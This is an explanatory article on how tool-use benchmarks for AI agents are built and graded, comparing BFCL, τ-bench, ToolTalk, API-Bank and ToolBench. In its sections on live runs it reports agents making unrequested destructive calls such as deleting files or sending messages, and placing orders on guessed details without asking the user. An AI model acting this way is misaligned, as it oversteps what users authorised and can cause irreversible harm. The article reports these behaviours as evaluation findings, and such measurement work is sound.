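# How tool-use benchmarks for AI agents test state, dialogue and interactivity

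## What a tool-use benchmark is made of

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well a language model uses software functions to do things like search for flights, change a calendar entry or refund a purchase. Developers use the scores to choose between models for customer service, office software and similar work, but scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tests differ in kind. In *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark from Apple, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 2 turns per test case in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) at the time, and about 29 in *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), whose test cases are customer-service conversations. A model could pass a typical BFCL item then with one correct function call, while passing a τ-bench item requires a whole conversation to succeed.

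### How a model calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer sends it a list of function descriptions along with the user's message. Each description gives the function's name, explains in plain language what the function does and when to use it, and includes a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which ones are required.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process in five steps. The developer's program sends the model a request that includes the descriptions. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program runs the function. It then sends the model a new request containing the output, and the model either writes its final answer or makes another call. A hard task may take many rounds. A single reply may also contain several calls, so each output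 carries an identifier that links it to its call.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models. The model receives only the function's schema and whatever the call returns, which may be an error message. It doesn't receive the function's code or the database behind it. Test builders rely on this. If the schemas and results have the same form, a model has little evidence to distinguish a shop's real order system from a small imitation, and a benchmark can use invented customers and orders so that mistakes don't affect real ones.

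An *agent* is the language model under test together with the program that runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building agent tests, uses the word the same way. A score therefore measures the model and the program together, and the same model may score higher or lower when someone rewrites the program.

### The parts of a test item

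In an invented task, Petra Lind has ordered a kettle and two mugs from an online shop. She paid $55, including $5 for delivery, and now wants to cancel the order and find out how much she will get back. The agent has to look up the order, cancel it and tell her the refund, which is $50 because the shop keeps the delivery fee. As a test item, the task has the following parts.

| Part | In the shop task | What the agent can see |
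|---|---|---|
| Starting world state | A database in which order 4417 belongs to Petra and has the status "pending", among many other customers' orders | Only what its tools return |
| Tools | `find_orders(email)`, `get_order(order_id)`, `cancel_order(order_id)` | The descriptions and the results |
| Request | Petra wants to cancel her kettle order and asks about the refund | All of it |
| User (optional) | A language model with instructions to play Petra, give her email address if asked, and agree to the cancellation | Only the messages "Petra" writes |
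| Policy document (optional) | Cancel pending orders only; get a clear yes first; keep the delivery fee | All of it |
| Grader | A program that looks for a cancelled order 4417, a $50 refund and a message to Petra with the right amount | Nothing |

The *world state* is the stored data and settings that tools read or change. Here it is the orders database; on a phone it might include the Wi-Fi switch. A good run could go like this. The agent asks Petra for her email address and calls `find_orders`, which returns order 4417. It calls `get_order`, sees that the order is still pending, tells her that she will get $50 back and asks whether to go ahead. She agrees. The agent calls `cancel_order`, which changes the order's status, books the refund and returns a confirmation. The agent then tells Petra that the order is cancelled. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, with its messages,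 tool calls and tool results in order.

Real benchmarks have the same parts on a larger scale. The retail part of τ-bench has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, along with 15 tools, a written policy and 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues hide the user's instructions and the expected result from the agent. They also hide the agent's tool calls from the simulated user, who sees only the agent's messages, like a customer on a chat line. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines a simulated customer, working tools, policies and fixed datasets. Other designs have fewer parts. Lu and colleagues define a ToolSandbox scenario as a starting state, opening messages, tools and grading criteria, with no separate policy document.

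*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a survey of environments for testing and training agents, describes the arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the environment is in state *s*<sub>t</sub>. The agent takes action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and the environment moves to state *s*<sub>t+1</sub> with probability *P*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>). The agent sees only observations, not the state itself, and picks each action with probability π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>), where *h*<sub>t</sub> is the history of its observations, actions and rewards so far. In the shop task, the actions are tool calls and messages to Petra, the observations are tool results and her replies, and the reward is one score that the grader gives at the end.

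The notation makes one practical point easy to state. In τ-bench, the database half of the environment is deterministic: the same call on the same data always has the same effect. The user half is random, because a language model samples each reply. Two runs of one task can therefore drift apart even if the agent behaves identically up to Petra's first answer. (The rule π goes by the name "policy" in this literature. It has nothing to do with the shop's policy document, but the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from it.)

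### Four questions to ask of a benchmark

Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from four design choices: whether the tools have state, whether a user replies, whether the test records the agent's own run, and whether the grader judges the result or the calls. Each choice changes what the shop task tests. Lu and colleagues compare benchmarks on similar criteria.

A *stateful tool* reads, changes or depends on the world state. If the agent mistypes an order number as 4471 when it calls a stateful `cancel_order`, another customer's order is cancelled in the database, where the agent can notice the mistake and the grader can find it. If `cancel_order` were a stub that returned "done" whatever the arguments, the agent could call it on the wrong order, or twice on the right one, and nothing later in the run would show the mistake.

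Stateful tools can also have a *state dependency*, which means that one tool works only after another has changed the world state. Suppose the shop locks every order while the warehouse packs it, and `cancel_order` returns an error until a new tool, `release_order`, has run. Petra doesn't know about the lock and won't mention it. The agent has to read the error, work out which tool removes the lock, and try again. A test with stubs can't include this problem.

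Many tool-use tests have no user beyond the opening request. Yao and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks for putting all the necessary information into the first instruction. In that style, the shop task would open with the order number, the wish to cancel and the permission to do so, and it would test whether the agent can turn a complete request into correct calls. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the customer or device owner during a test. With one in place, the agent must find out which order Petra means, explain the refund before acting, and cope if she changes her mind. The drawback is that the test then includes a second language model, which can make mistakes of its own.

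The simulated user may have tools too. Suppose Petra has to approve the cancellation in the shop's phone app. The agent cannot do this for her, so it must get her to do it and check that she did. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) call this *dual control* in *τ²-Bench*, meaning that both the agent and the simulated user have tools that change the world state. Their example is telephone support, where the customer has to restart the phone or switch off airplane mode while the agent changes settings on the company's side. They call earlier conversational benchmarks single-control because the user could only supply information.

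Benchmarks also differ in whose run they record, a less visible choice that probably changes the meaning of a score more than the others do. A test is *on-policy* if each step follows from what the tested agent did before, and *off-policy* if the agent continues a history written in advance, whatever it would have done itself. An off-policy version of the shop task might give the agent a prewritten conversation in which somebody has already found order 4417 and Petra has already said yes, then ask for the next call. Most agents would give the right answer, `cancel_order("4417")`. But an agent that would have searched under the wrong email address still gets full marks, because the order has already been found in the written history. Lu and colleagues make this criticism of API-Bank and ToolTalk, two benchmarks from 2023 that replay prepared dialogues.

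Prepared histories take few resources to run, put every agent in exactly the same situation, and make it easier to trace a wrong answer to one particular step. An on-policy run gives up these advantages to show whether an agent can handle the consequences of its own earlier steps. The choice between them is also tied to the choice about users. A simulated user who responds to the agent makes the run on-policy, because the replies depend on what the agent wrote. But a run can also be on-policy without further user messages, if the agent gets one complete request and then works with live tools for many rounds.

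The last part is the grader, which may compare the agent's calls with a list of expected calls, here `get_order("4417")` and `cancel_order("4417")`. If the match is strict, an agent that finds the order through Petra's email address fails because that route isn't on the list. An agent that makes both calls and then wrongly promises Petra $55 passes, unless something else checks the message. *Outcome-based grading* scores a run by the world state it leaves behind, and sometimes by what the user was told, but not by the calls made. It accepts the email route, and it catches the promise of $55 if the grader checks messages. Anthropic's reason for looking at the database is that an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

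Grading only the outcome can also miss policy violations. An agent that cancels Petra's order without waiting for her to confirm has broken the shop's policy, yet it leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own grader. Some test designers therefore combine grading methods. For a refund task, Anthropic sketches a grader that checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, limits the conversation to ten turns, and has a language model judge whether the agent showed empathy. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues select the criteria for each task from several options, including the state of the database, the information the user received, and whether particular calls were made.

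### The same questions in dialogue research

Researchers in task-oriented dialogue, the study of systems that book tables or trains through conversation, faced all four questions before language-model agents existed. For *MultiWOZ* (2018), Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues recruited online workers to play tourists and clerks. The tourist received a goal bit by bit, and the clerk queried a database through a web form. They produced 10,438 written conversations. A system can train on most of these and write replies for the rest, so the usual test on this material is off-policy. Besides wording, the scores already covered whether the system offered a suitable hotel or restaurant and whether it answered every question about it. The team also warned that evaluation without direct interaction with real users can mislead.

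A year later, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) came close to the modern function description in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*. Their Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset describes each service in natural language, with a list of "intents" it can carry out and the "slots" each intent needs, and the test set includes services absent from training. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, maps intents to tools and required slots to required arguments. However, the older systems had to write out the state of the conversation at every turn as a table of slots and values, while an agent keeps that state implicit and makes the call directly.

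The dispute between replayed and live tests is equally old. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (2020) contrasts corpus-based evaluation, which cuts a dialogue into one-step reply tasks and is easy to reproduce, with interactive evaluation, which is closer to real use but costly and hard to repeat. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues measured the gap with systems built on MultiWOZ. One system, DAMD, succeeded 60.4% of the time when scored turn by turn on recorded dialogues and 48.5% of the time in live conversation with a simulated user. Another, TSCP, fell from 45.3% to 11.8%. The two success rates are computed slightly differently, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide, but Takanobu and colleagues traced part of it to a cause that no replayed test can show. The earlier turns in a recorded dialogue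 are always correct, whereas a system that misses the price range in a live conversation carries the error into the next turn. In one of their sample conversations, the simulated user keeps asking for a postcode and never gets it.

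## Comparing calls with a written answer

The simplest way to test tool use is to ask a model for a function call and compare it with an answer key. The model gets one request and some function descriptions, and replies once. No database has to change, and the test builder doesn't need working functions. Versions 1 and 2 of BFCL rely mainly on this design, while versions 3 and 4 add conversations and longer tasks with working tools.

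Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the field had no standard test before theirs because it is hard to decide when a function call is valid and hard to collect varied functions from real use. They grade the form of a call without running it, so one program can grade calls to thousands of functions. In 2024 Lu and colleagues counted 1,193 tools in BFCL, against 34 in their own ToolSandbox, where every tool has to work. Version 2 of BFCL added 2,251 items built on functions from companies and open-source developers, according to LLM Stats' *BFCL v2*. The answers to new items are less likely to be in a model's training data. Score tables label these items "live" and the older ones "non-live", but "live" refers only to where the functions came from.

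### Checking one call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the benchmark for another test framework, reprints a complete item. A user asks for the odds of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, in a game where the die shows a six 60% of the time. The model gets one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required arguments: the integers `n` (number of trials) and `k` (number of successes), and the decimal number `p` (probability of success). The answer key contains the call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

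The checker first parses the reply into an abstract syntax tree, a branching structure that represents code. The function's name is at the top, with each argument and its value below it, so differences in spacing don't matter. The checker then compares the tree with the function description and the answer key. It checks, in order, the function name, whether every required argument is present, the type of each value, and the value itself. If any check fails, the item fails. The answer key can list several acceptable values for one argument, such as "IL" and "Illinois" for a state.

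| Model's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | Passes |
| "The chance is about 0.13%." | Fails: there is no call to parse |
| `binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | Fails: wrong function name |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)` | Fails: required argument `p` is missing |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p="0.6")` | Fails: `p` is text instead of a number |
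| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.167)` | Fails: wrong value for `p` |

The last reply fails even though its function name, arguments and types are all correct. The model used the odds of an ordinary die and ignored what the user said about this one, so the function would return about 13% instead of 0.13%. A checker that tested only the name, arguments and types would miss this hundredfold error.

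BFCL puts the dice item in a group that it grades differently. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) describes the grader for that group as running the model's call and the reference call, then comparing the outputs. This method can accept a correct call that the syntax-tree check rejects. For example, five sixes in 20 rolls is the same event as 15 rolls that aren't sixes, so `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` gives the same probability as the reference call, give or take a rounding error.

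### Several calls, or none

BFCL sorts its single-turn items by how many functions they offer and how many calls they need. A "simple" item offers one function and needs one call. A "multiple" item offers several functions, of which one fits. "Parallel" items need several calls at once, and "parallel multiple" items also offer several functions. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to send each request to the cheapest adequate model, discusses an item that asks for the sales tax on three purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. The item needs three calls to `calculate_sales_tax`, which count as correct in any order because none needs another's result.

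The scoring is all-or-nothing, so a model that handles Chicago and Sacramento but omits Portland gets zero. This heavily penalizes models that tend to leave out calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models that learned function calling from three synthetic datasets. On the parallel multiple items, the model trained on ToolACE produced the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 36% of cases and made other matching errors in only 7%. The other two models got the number wrong in 10% and 5.5% of cases. Since this error can only occur on items that need several calls, an average over all categories largely hides it.

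Other items test whether a model abstains. In BFCL's 240 "irrelevance" items, none of the offered functions fits the request, and the model passes by making no call. In the same comparison, the three models failed 17, 11 and 6 of these, each time because the offered function resembled the request in its name or arguments. One model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". A model that never called anything would pass all of these items, so version 2 also includes relevance items, where the model should make a call. The abstention test is still fairly easy, because the offered functions often have little to do with the request. ToolSandbox instead withholds one necessary tool from a set that otherwise fits.

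### What exact matching is good for

Together, these categories test whether a model can produce a well-formed call, pick the right tool, fill in the arguments and make no call when no tool fits. An agent that can't do this reliably will struggle with longer tasks. Wrong answers are also easy to diagnose, since the checker can report which comparison failed.

The other advantage of matching, for a test of single calls, is repeatable scoring at almost no cost. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, rates BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because a fixed program does the grading instead of a language model. Agarwal and colleagues tried a model as judge for their own project but gave it up because it was expensive and inconsistent, and often accepted calls whose argument values were slightly wrong. They couldn't run the calls either, since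 many of the functions belonged to private services.

But whoever writes the answer key has to foresee every valid answer. Agarwal and colleagues examined calls that BFCL's checker had rejected, across five datasets, and found several kinds that were wrongly rejected. One model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and its call failed because the key listed them in the opposite order and the checker compares lists in order. Another call failed for a missing argument because it left out a page number, although the documented default was 0, the same value as in the key.

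On BFCL's own single-turn items, these faults have a modest effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% on 2,351 items with the official checker and 86.7% with a more tolerant one that Agarwal and colleagues wrote. The tolerant checker accepted 67 calls that the official one had rejected, nearly a fifth of the model's apparent errors. On other datasets, the official checker failed badly. The same model scored 44.0% on Glaive, a large function-calling dataset, with BFCL's checker and 88.5% with the tolerant one. BFCL's checker suits BFCL's own answer keys, so a developer who uses it on a different dataset may mostly measure the mismatch between the checker and that dataset's keys.

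### Replaying a conversation

The off-policy benchmarks API-Bank and ToolTalk extend the answer key to whole conversations. Each conversation is a complete script, written beforehand, with the user's messages, the calls the assistant should make, their results and the assistant's replies.

For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working tools and paid annotators about $8 per dialogue. They discarded more than a fifth of the dialogues for poor quality, which left 314 dialogues with 753 calls. They compare calls more leniently than BFCL does, counting a call as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. GPT-4 got 63.7% of calls right when it was given the tool descriptions, and 37.0% when it first had to find the tool through a search function.

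One of their sample dialogues shows how replay can keep a mistake in one call from affecting the next. A user wants a reminder about a sales report and gives a username and password. The assistant has to call `GetUserToken`, which returns a code that identifies the user, and then pass that code to `AddReminder`. Suppose a model mistypes the password in the first call. In a real run it would have no code, and unless it noticed and tried again, the user would get no reminder. In replay, the written history supplies the right code anyway, so the model gets the second call right and scores one out of two on a task that would have failed in real use.

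This describes most of API-Bank, but the hardest group, 50 of the 314 dialogues, is closer to a live run. In that group, the model gets a single complex request, searches for tools itself and receives a result after each call.

*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) runs tools live within each turn but starts the next turn from a prewritten history. It has 78 conversations built around 28 simulated tools for things like email, calendars and alarms. After each user message, the agent can make any number of calls. The tools run and return real results, so the agent can read an error message and try again. The turn ends when the agent writes a reply. The test program then replaces the agent's calls and reply in the history with the prewritten ones and moves on to the next user message.

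A common error in ToolTalk's results is calling a tool too early. For example, a user says "I want to create an event" without giving a time, and the model invents one and creates the event at once. Such premature calls made up 32% of GPT-4's failing turns. Suppose that in the script the assistant instead asks for the time, and the user answers "10 am". At the next turn, the agent's history contains a question it never asked, along with the answer, and the agent creates the event correctly. A real user would now have two events in the calendar and might wonder where the first one came from. The agent would have to notice the extra event, delete it and explain. ToolTalk records the first event as an incorrect action and fails the conversation, but it can't show whether the agent would have repaired the damage or made it worse.

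Both benchmarks have tools that change stored data. API-Bank's calls can write to its databases, and ToolTalk's can send emails or delete alarms. Stateful tools alone don't make a test interactive, because in a replay the script still determines what the agent sees at each new turn.

### Valid routes that fail

Like any strict list of expected calls, a written conversation fixes one route to the goal. Farn and Shin were aware of the problem and left some room. They compare lookups by their results, ignore the order of an email's recipients, and accept free text that is close enough in meaning. Their rule for a whole conversation is still strict. Let *G* be the set of reference calls, *M* the set of reference calls that the agent matched, and *I* the set of its incorrect actions, meaning calls that ran without error, could change something and match nothing in the reference. Then

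success = (*M* = *G*) and (*I* = ∅).

An agent can make extra lookups without penalty, because they don't enter *I*, but it fails if it skips one that is in the reference. For example, if the reference finds a colleague's address with `QueryUser` and then calls `SendEmail`, an agent that finds the address in an old message with `SearchInbox` and sends an identical email fails, because it has missed a call in *G*. An agent that sets an alarm for the wrong hour and then deletes it also fails, because the wrong alarm stays in *I*. Strictness is easier to defend in this second case. As Farn and Shin point out, some actions can't be undone, and a test that ignored every corrected mistake would be too lenient on an agent that emails the wrong person. Under this rule, GPT-4 succeeded in 92.8% of the 28 easy conversations, which need one tool call each, and in 50% of the 50 hard ones, which need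 at least three.

Clarifying questions are particularly hard to score by replay, because a replayed test can reward a question only where the script also has one. Agarwal and colleagues had to clean up ConFETTI, a set of 109 human-written conversations that they scored turn by turn. In 85 of its 506 turns the date was ambiguous, usually because the user gave no year, as in "fly on the 25th of December", while the answer key contained a full date such as 2023-12-25. A model that asked which year the user meant would have failed. They added the missing information to the user's message, which was a sensible fix but also removed the reason to ask.

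### Scores near the ceiling

By 2025 the strongest models had largely mastered single-turn calls. Patil and colleagues wrote that leading models "excel" at them but that memory and long tasks remain difficult. Scores on these calls had also stopped ranking models in a believable order. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) gives results from the official BFCL script in August of that year. On the non-live items, Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 86.4%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85.0%, GPT-4o at 83.9% and GPT-5 at 72.9%. After further training on function calling, Qwen3-4B scored 88.5% on the non-live items and 81.3% on the live items, where GPT-5 scored 58.3%.

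The pattern held a year later. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, ran 14 models on 309 single-turn items from BFCL version 4. With ordinary tool calls, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 81.9%. Only three of the other 13 models did better, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 86.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2%. Small differences mean little, because each score has a margin of error of about four or five points and Patel and colleagues used their own scoring program. Still, scores barely improved over twenty months of progress in the models. Results on other data of this kind are similar. All eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tried, small and large, solved the same 74% of Glaive.

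These scores mostly lie between 70% and 90%, while "saturated" usually suggests scores close to 100%. The 67 wrongly rejected calls suggest that some of the remaining gap comes from the checker. Some of it probably also comes from habits that the format penalises. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on the non-live multiple items and exactly 0% in every parallel category. A model that can choose the right function among several can surely call a function three times. More likely, o3 made its calls one at a time, or the test set-up didn't let it send several together. In a real application, making the calls one at a time would take slightly longer, but the user would still get all three tax amounts.

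Abstention is a partial exception, because in a summary for general readers, Patil and colleagues list deciding when not to act among the things the best models still get wrong, along with remembering context and managing long conversations. The weights in BFCL's overall score have changed accordingly. In version 4, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, live, non-live and irrelevance items count for 10% each, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and agentic tasks, such as web search and memory, for 40%.

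## Recording what the agent does in a live run

In an on-policy run, unlike in a replay, the agent sees the real result or error after each of its own calls and uses it to choose the next step. The trajectory therefore also includes repairs and detours that no test author expected.

One task in BFCL version 3 involves starting a simulated car. The reference solution engages the parking brake, locks the doors, presses the brake pedal and starts the engine, which won't start while a door is unlocked. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that Google's Gemma models repeatedly sent the lock function the text "false" where it requires a true-or-false value. The doors never locked, so the steps that depended on them failed. A comparison with an answer key would record one argument of the wrong type, but in a live run the same error makes the task fail unless the agent notices and tries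 again.

### Recoveries and wasted calls

Agents often try again after a failed call. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on BFCL conversations, one turn at a time, and let each model keep calling tools within the turn. Between 12% and 45% of a model's correct turns included at least one failed call. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed some of these successes. The higher figures are probably inflated because the test program required a tool call in every request. Seven of the models typically kept calling tools up to the limit of 21, so some of the failed calls may have come after the work was done. For Kimi-K2.5, which could end its own turns, the figure was 17.5%.

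Wasted calls are harder to judge. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the logs of 13 models on the same 200 BFCL conversations and counted every call beyond the reference solution. Falcon3-3B, a small open model, repeated a lookup 334 times when nothing had changed since the last one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did so, but it made 459 lookups that the reference solution lacks, and some of those may have been sensible checks before it changed anything. Even sensible extra steps cost money, because every step sends the whole conversation to the model again. Among the models that made any calls, steps consisting only of surplus calls accounted for 2% to 28% of each model's input.

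### ToolBench and its judge

The tools in a live test can be real web services. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench from APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. They collected 53,190 APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI and kept 16,464 after filtering out the unreliable ones. These cover 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather. ChatGPT wrote the tasks from the documentation of a few APIs at a time, making up requests that would need them, so a task may combine several tools.

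At each step, the agent writes down its reasoning, names an API and fills in the parameters. The program sends the request to the web service and returns the response. The agent ends the run by calling one of two extra functions, either to deliver a final answer or to give up.

In early trials, Qin and colleagues saw errors spread in such runs. An agent that made one wrong call could get stuck repeating it or start inventing APIs. They therefore added a search method that lets the agent abandon a path that looks hopeless, go back to an earlier step and try a different call. This suits tasks that look up information, but it would suit sending emails less well, since going back a step doesn't undo an email already sent.

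ToolBench has no answer key for these runs, because the services change over time and a task may have countless valid solutions. Its grader, ToolEval, uses ChatGPT as the judge. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completes within a limited budget. The *win rate* is the share of tasks on which the judge prefers the agent's solution to another, usually one from ChatGPT working without search. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% on wins.

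### Why the scores didn't repeat

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran four of the original set-ups on one group of ToolBench tasks. All four scored lower than Qin and colleagues had reported. One likely cause was that many of the web services failed. When Guo and colleagues called the APIs again, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, and the rest returned errors or refused the benchmark's access key. An agent that picks the right API may therefore get an error and fail a task it would have passed the year before. To test the effect, they switched off some of the working tools, and the models' scores fell.

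ToolEval's judge first decides whether a task is solvable, and an agent passes every task that the judge calls unsolvable, whatever it answers. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks three times with search and three times without. In the first run without search, the judge called 23 tasks unsolvable and accepted 19 answers as solutions, and the pass rate was 33.0%. With search, the first run had 68 tasks called unsolvable, 17 accepted answers and a pass rate of 50.5%. The apparent benefit of search in these two runs therefore came mainly from the judge calling more of the tasks unsolvable.

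*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) had both problems. It reached the services through private RapidAPI accounts because ToolBench's server was temporarily offline, and its pass rates depended heavily on which version of GPT did the judging. Lu and colleagues object more generally that a score from a language model alone is hard to trust and interpret.

### Cached and simulated services

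StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tools and many of its tasks but puts a virtual server between the agent and the web. The server first looks for a stored response to the same API call with the same arguments. If it finds none, it tries the real service. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible response from the API's documentation and up to five real calls to that API, if the store has any. The server stores the new response, so the next agent to make that call gets the same answer. By February 2024, the store held 164,980 responses.

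Guo and colleagues also fixed the list of tasks by having three language models assess all 1,100 test tasks for solvability, which left 765. GPT-4 Turbo became the judge, and for the new pass rate it decides only whether an answer solves the task. With these changes, GPT-3.5 passed 46.6% of tasks without search and 63.0% with it, so search did help. Repeating the judging changed these averages by only about one percentage point, but each model ran only once, so that figure doesn't include variation in the agent's own behavior.

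Pass rates and win rates can rank agents differently. GPT-4 Turbo without search had a pass rate of 53.1%, ten points below GPT-3.5 with search, but its win rate was higher (71.3% against 64.7%). A developer who wants one number has to decide whether completing tasks matters more than giving answers the judge prefers.

StableToolBench is still in use. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs and uses it as the simulated environment, and *ParaTool* (2026) uses StableToolBench for its tests. But a store of recorded responses can't represent lasting changes, because it looks up each response only by the API and the arguments. Once it holds a reply to "list my bookings", the agent gets the same list before and after it books a flight.

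### BFCL version 3: live tools and a scripted user

BFCL version 3 replaces web services with small simulated ones that keep track of what the agent has done. The eight services include a file system, a trading account, travel booking and a car, with 128 functions in all. The test has 200 conversations, each in four variants. In the base variant, Kovalenko and Redchych counted 734 user turns and 1,142 reference calls, so a typical conversation has three or four user messages, each needing one or two calls.

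BFCL is halfway between a replay and a fully live conversation. After each user message, the agent can call tools for about 20 steps, read the results and correct itself. Unlike ToolTalk, BFCL carries the agent's own calls, and the state they produced, into the next turn. But the user messages are scripted, so if the agent asks a question, it gets the next message in the script instead of a reply.

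The checker makes two comparisons after each turn. In one conversation that Agarwal and colleagues reprint, the user has put Omega Industries on a watchlist and now wants to buy 150 shares at the current price. The reference solution is to look up the price, $457.23, and place the order.

- **State.** The program runs the reference calls on a second copy of the trading account and compares the two copies. An order for 1,500 shares, or at $557.23, makes them differ, and the turn fails.
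- **Required responses.** Every result that the reference calls returned must be among the results the agent has received so far, in any order. This covers lookups, which leave no trace in the account. An agent that guessed $457.23 correctly without ever looking it up would pass the state check and fail this one.

The conversation passes only if every turn does. The agent may take a different route, and it may make mistakes if it corrects them within the same turn. Neither comparison covers what the agent tells the user.

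Extra calls don't lower the score if the final state is correct, so an agent can delete a file and create it again without losing a point. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the logs and failed any conversation in which the agent made an unrequested destructive call, such as deleting a file or sending a message, or repeated a write that had a further effect. On the base variant, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for function calling, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and moved ahead of it. The size of the penalty depends on which calls count as destructive, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost at least 14 points under every definition they tried.

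The silent user can also lower the scores of agents that ask for confirmation. In 322 of the 734 base turns, the reference solution does something destructive without asking first. An agent that stops to ask "Shall I go ahead?" makes no tool call, so it fails the turn if the reference contains one. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a user script that answers such questions with fixed replies. With these replies, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 49.1% to 53.5% across the four variants. None of the seven open models gained measurably, because some hardly ever asked and others asked but didn't reliably act on the answer.

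### When something is missing

The other three variants each change the base conversations in one way.

| Variant | What changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function | The program withholds a necessary tool when the user asks for the task and supplies it one turn later | Explain or ask, then finish the task when the tool appears |
| Missing parameter | The user leaves out a necessary value and gives it in the next message | Ask for the value, then finish the task |
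| Long context | The services contain a lot of irrelevant material, such as filler files | Complete the same task as before |

In one missing-parameter item, the user wants to convert "some gallons" to litres, and the next message gives the amount as 60 gallons. *Critical-State RL* (2026) explains that in the missing-function variant, the next user message is empty, and the program fills it with a fixed notice that the tool is now available. The long-context variant also tests the computer set-up. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, between 1 and 62 of the 200 conversations ended early, depending on the open model, because the text no longer fitted into the model's input.

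By BFCL's definition, the agent should ask or explain when something is missing, but the checker doesn't test whether it does. Liu and Han found that the checker skips that turn because the reference solution has no calls there to compare. The developers added a check for this turn in October 2024 but removed it eight days later, after deciding to test only whether the agent can do the task once it has what was missing.

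This can produce odd verdicts. In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock, then gives Apple's ticker symbol, AAPL, in the next message. Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL and placed the order after the first message. When the second message came, the model had nothing left to do, so it made no call and failed the item. GPT-5.4, which Liu and Han had told to act without asking, tried to buy a nonexistent stock called PROM. The simulator rejected the order, and the model went on to pass.

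Liu and Han then scored the agent's decision to act or hold back, which the checker doesn't score. They paired 223 incomplete requests with their complete versions in the base variant. An agent should attempt the action when the request is complete and hold back when it isn't, so always acting and always asking both score 50%. GPT-5.4 did best of seven models, with 80.7%. Its official score on the same incomplete requests was 32.7%, which put it sixth.

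The instruction to act without asking raised GPT-5.4's official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the variant, with no detectable change in how well it chose between acting and asking. But the checker was not the cause of all the earlier failures, some of which a real user would also have minded. Liu and Han examined 83 items that went from fail to pass. In about 55% of them, the model had originally asked, received the information and then gone silent on a later turn.

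### Version 4 and the current scores

Version 4 of BFCL keeps these conversations and adds tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. The memory tasks require the agent to store information and read it back. The format tests check whether a model still makes correct calls when the required format changes. Web search and memory each count for 20% of the overall score, and format sensitivity does not count toward it.

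As of late October 2026, the official leaderboard had last been updated on 12 April. LLM Reference lists the top three overall scores as 77.5%, 73.2% and 72.5%, but doesn't name the models. The table shows some of the lower-ranked entries, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Non-live | Live | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (thinking) | 72.4 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 55.7 | 87.6 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
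| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 69.6 | 58.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 88.3 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| o3 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 81.9 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
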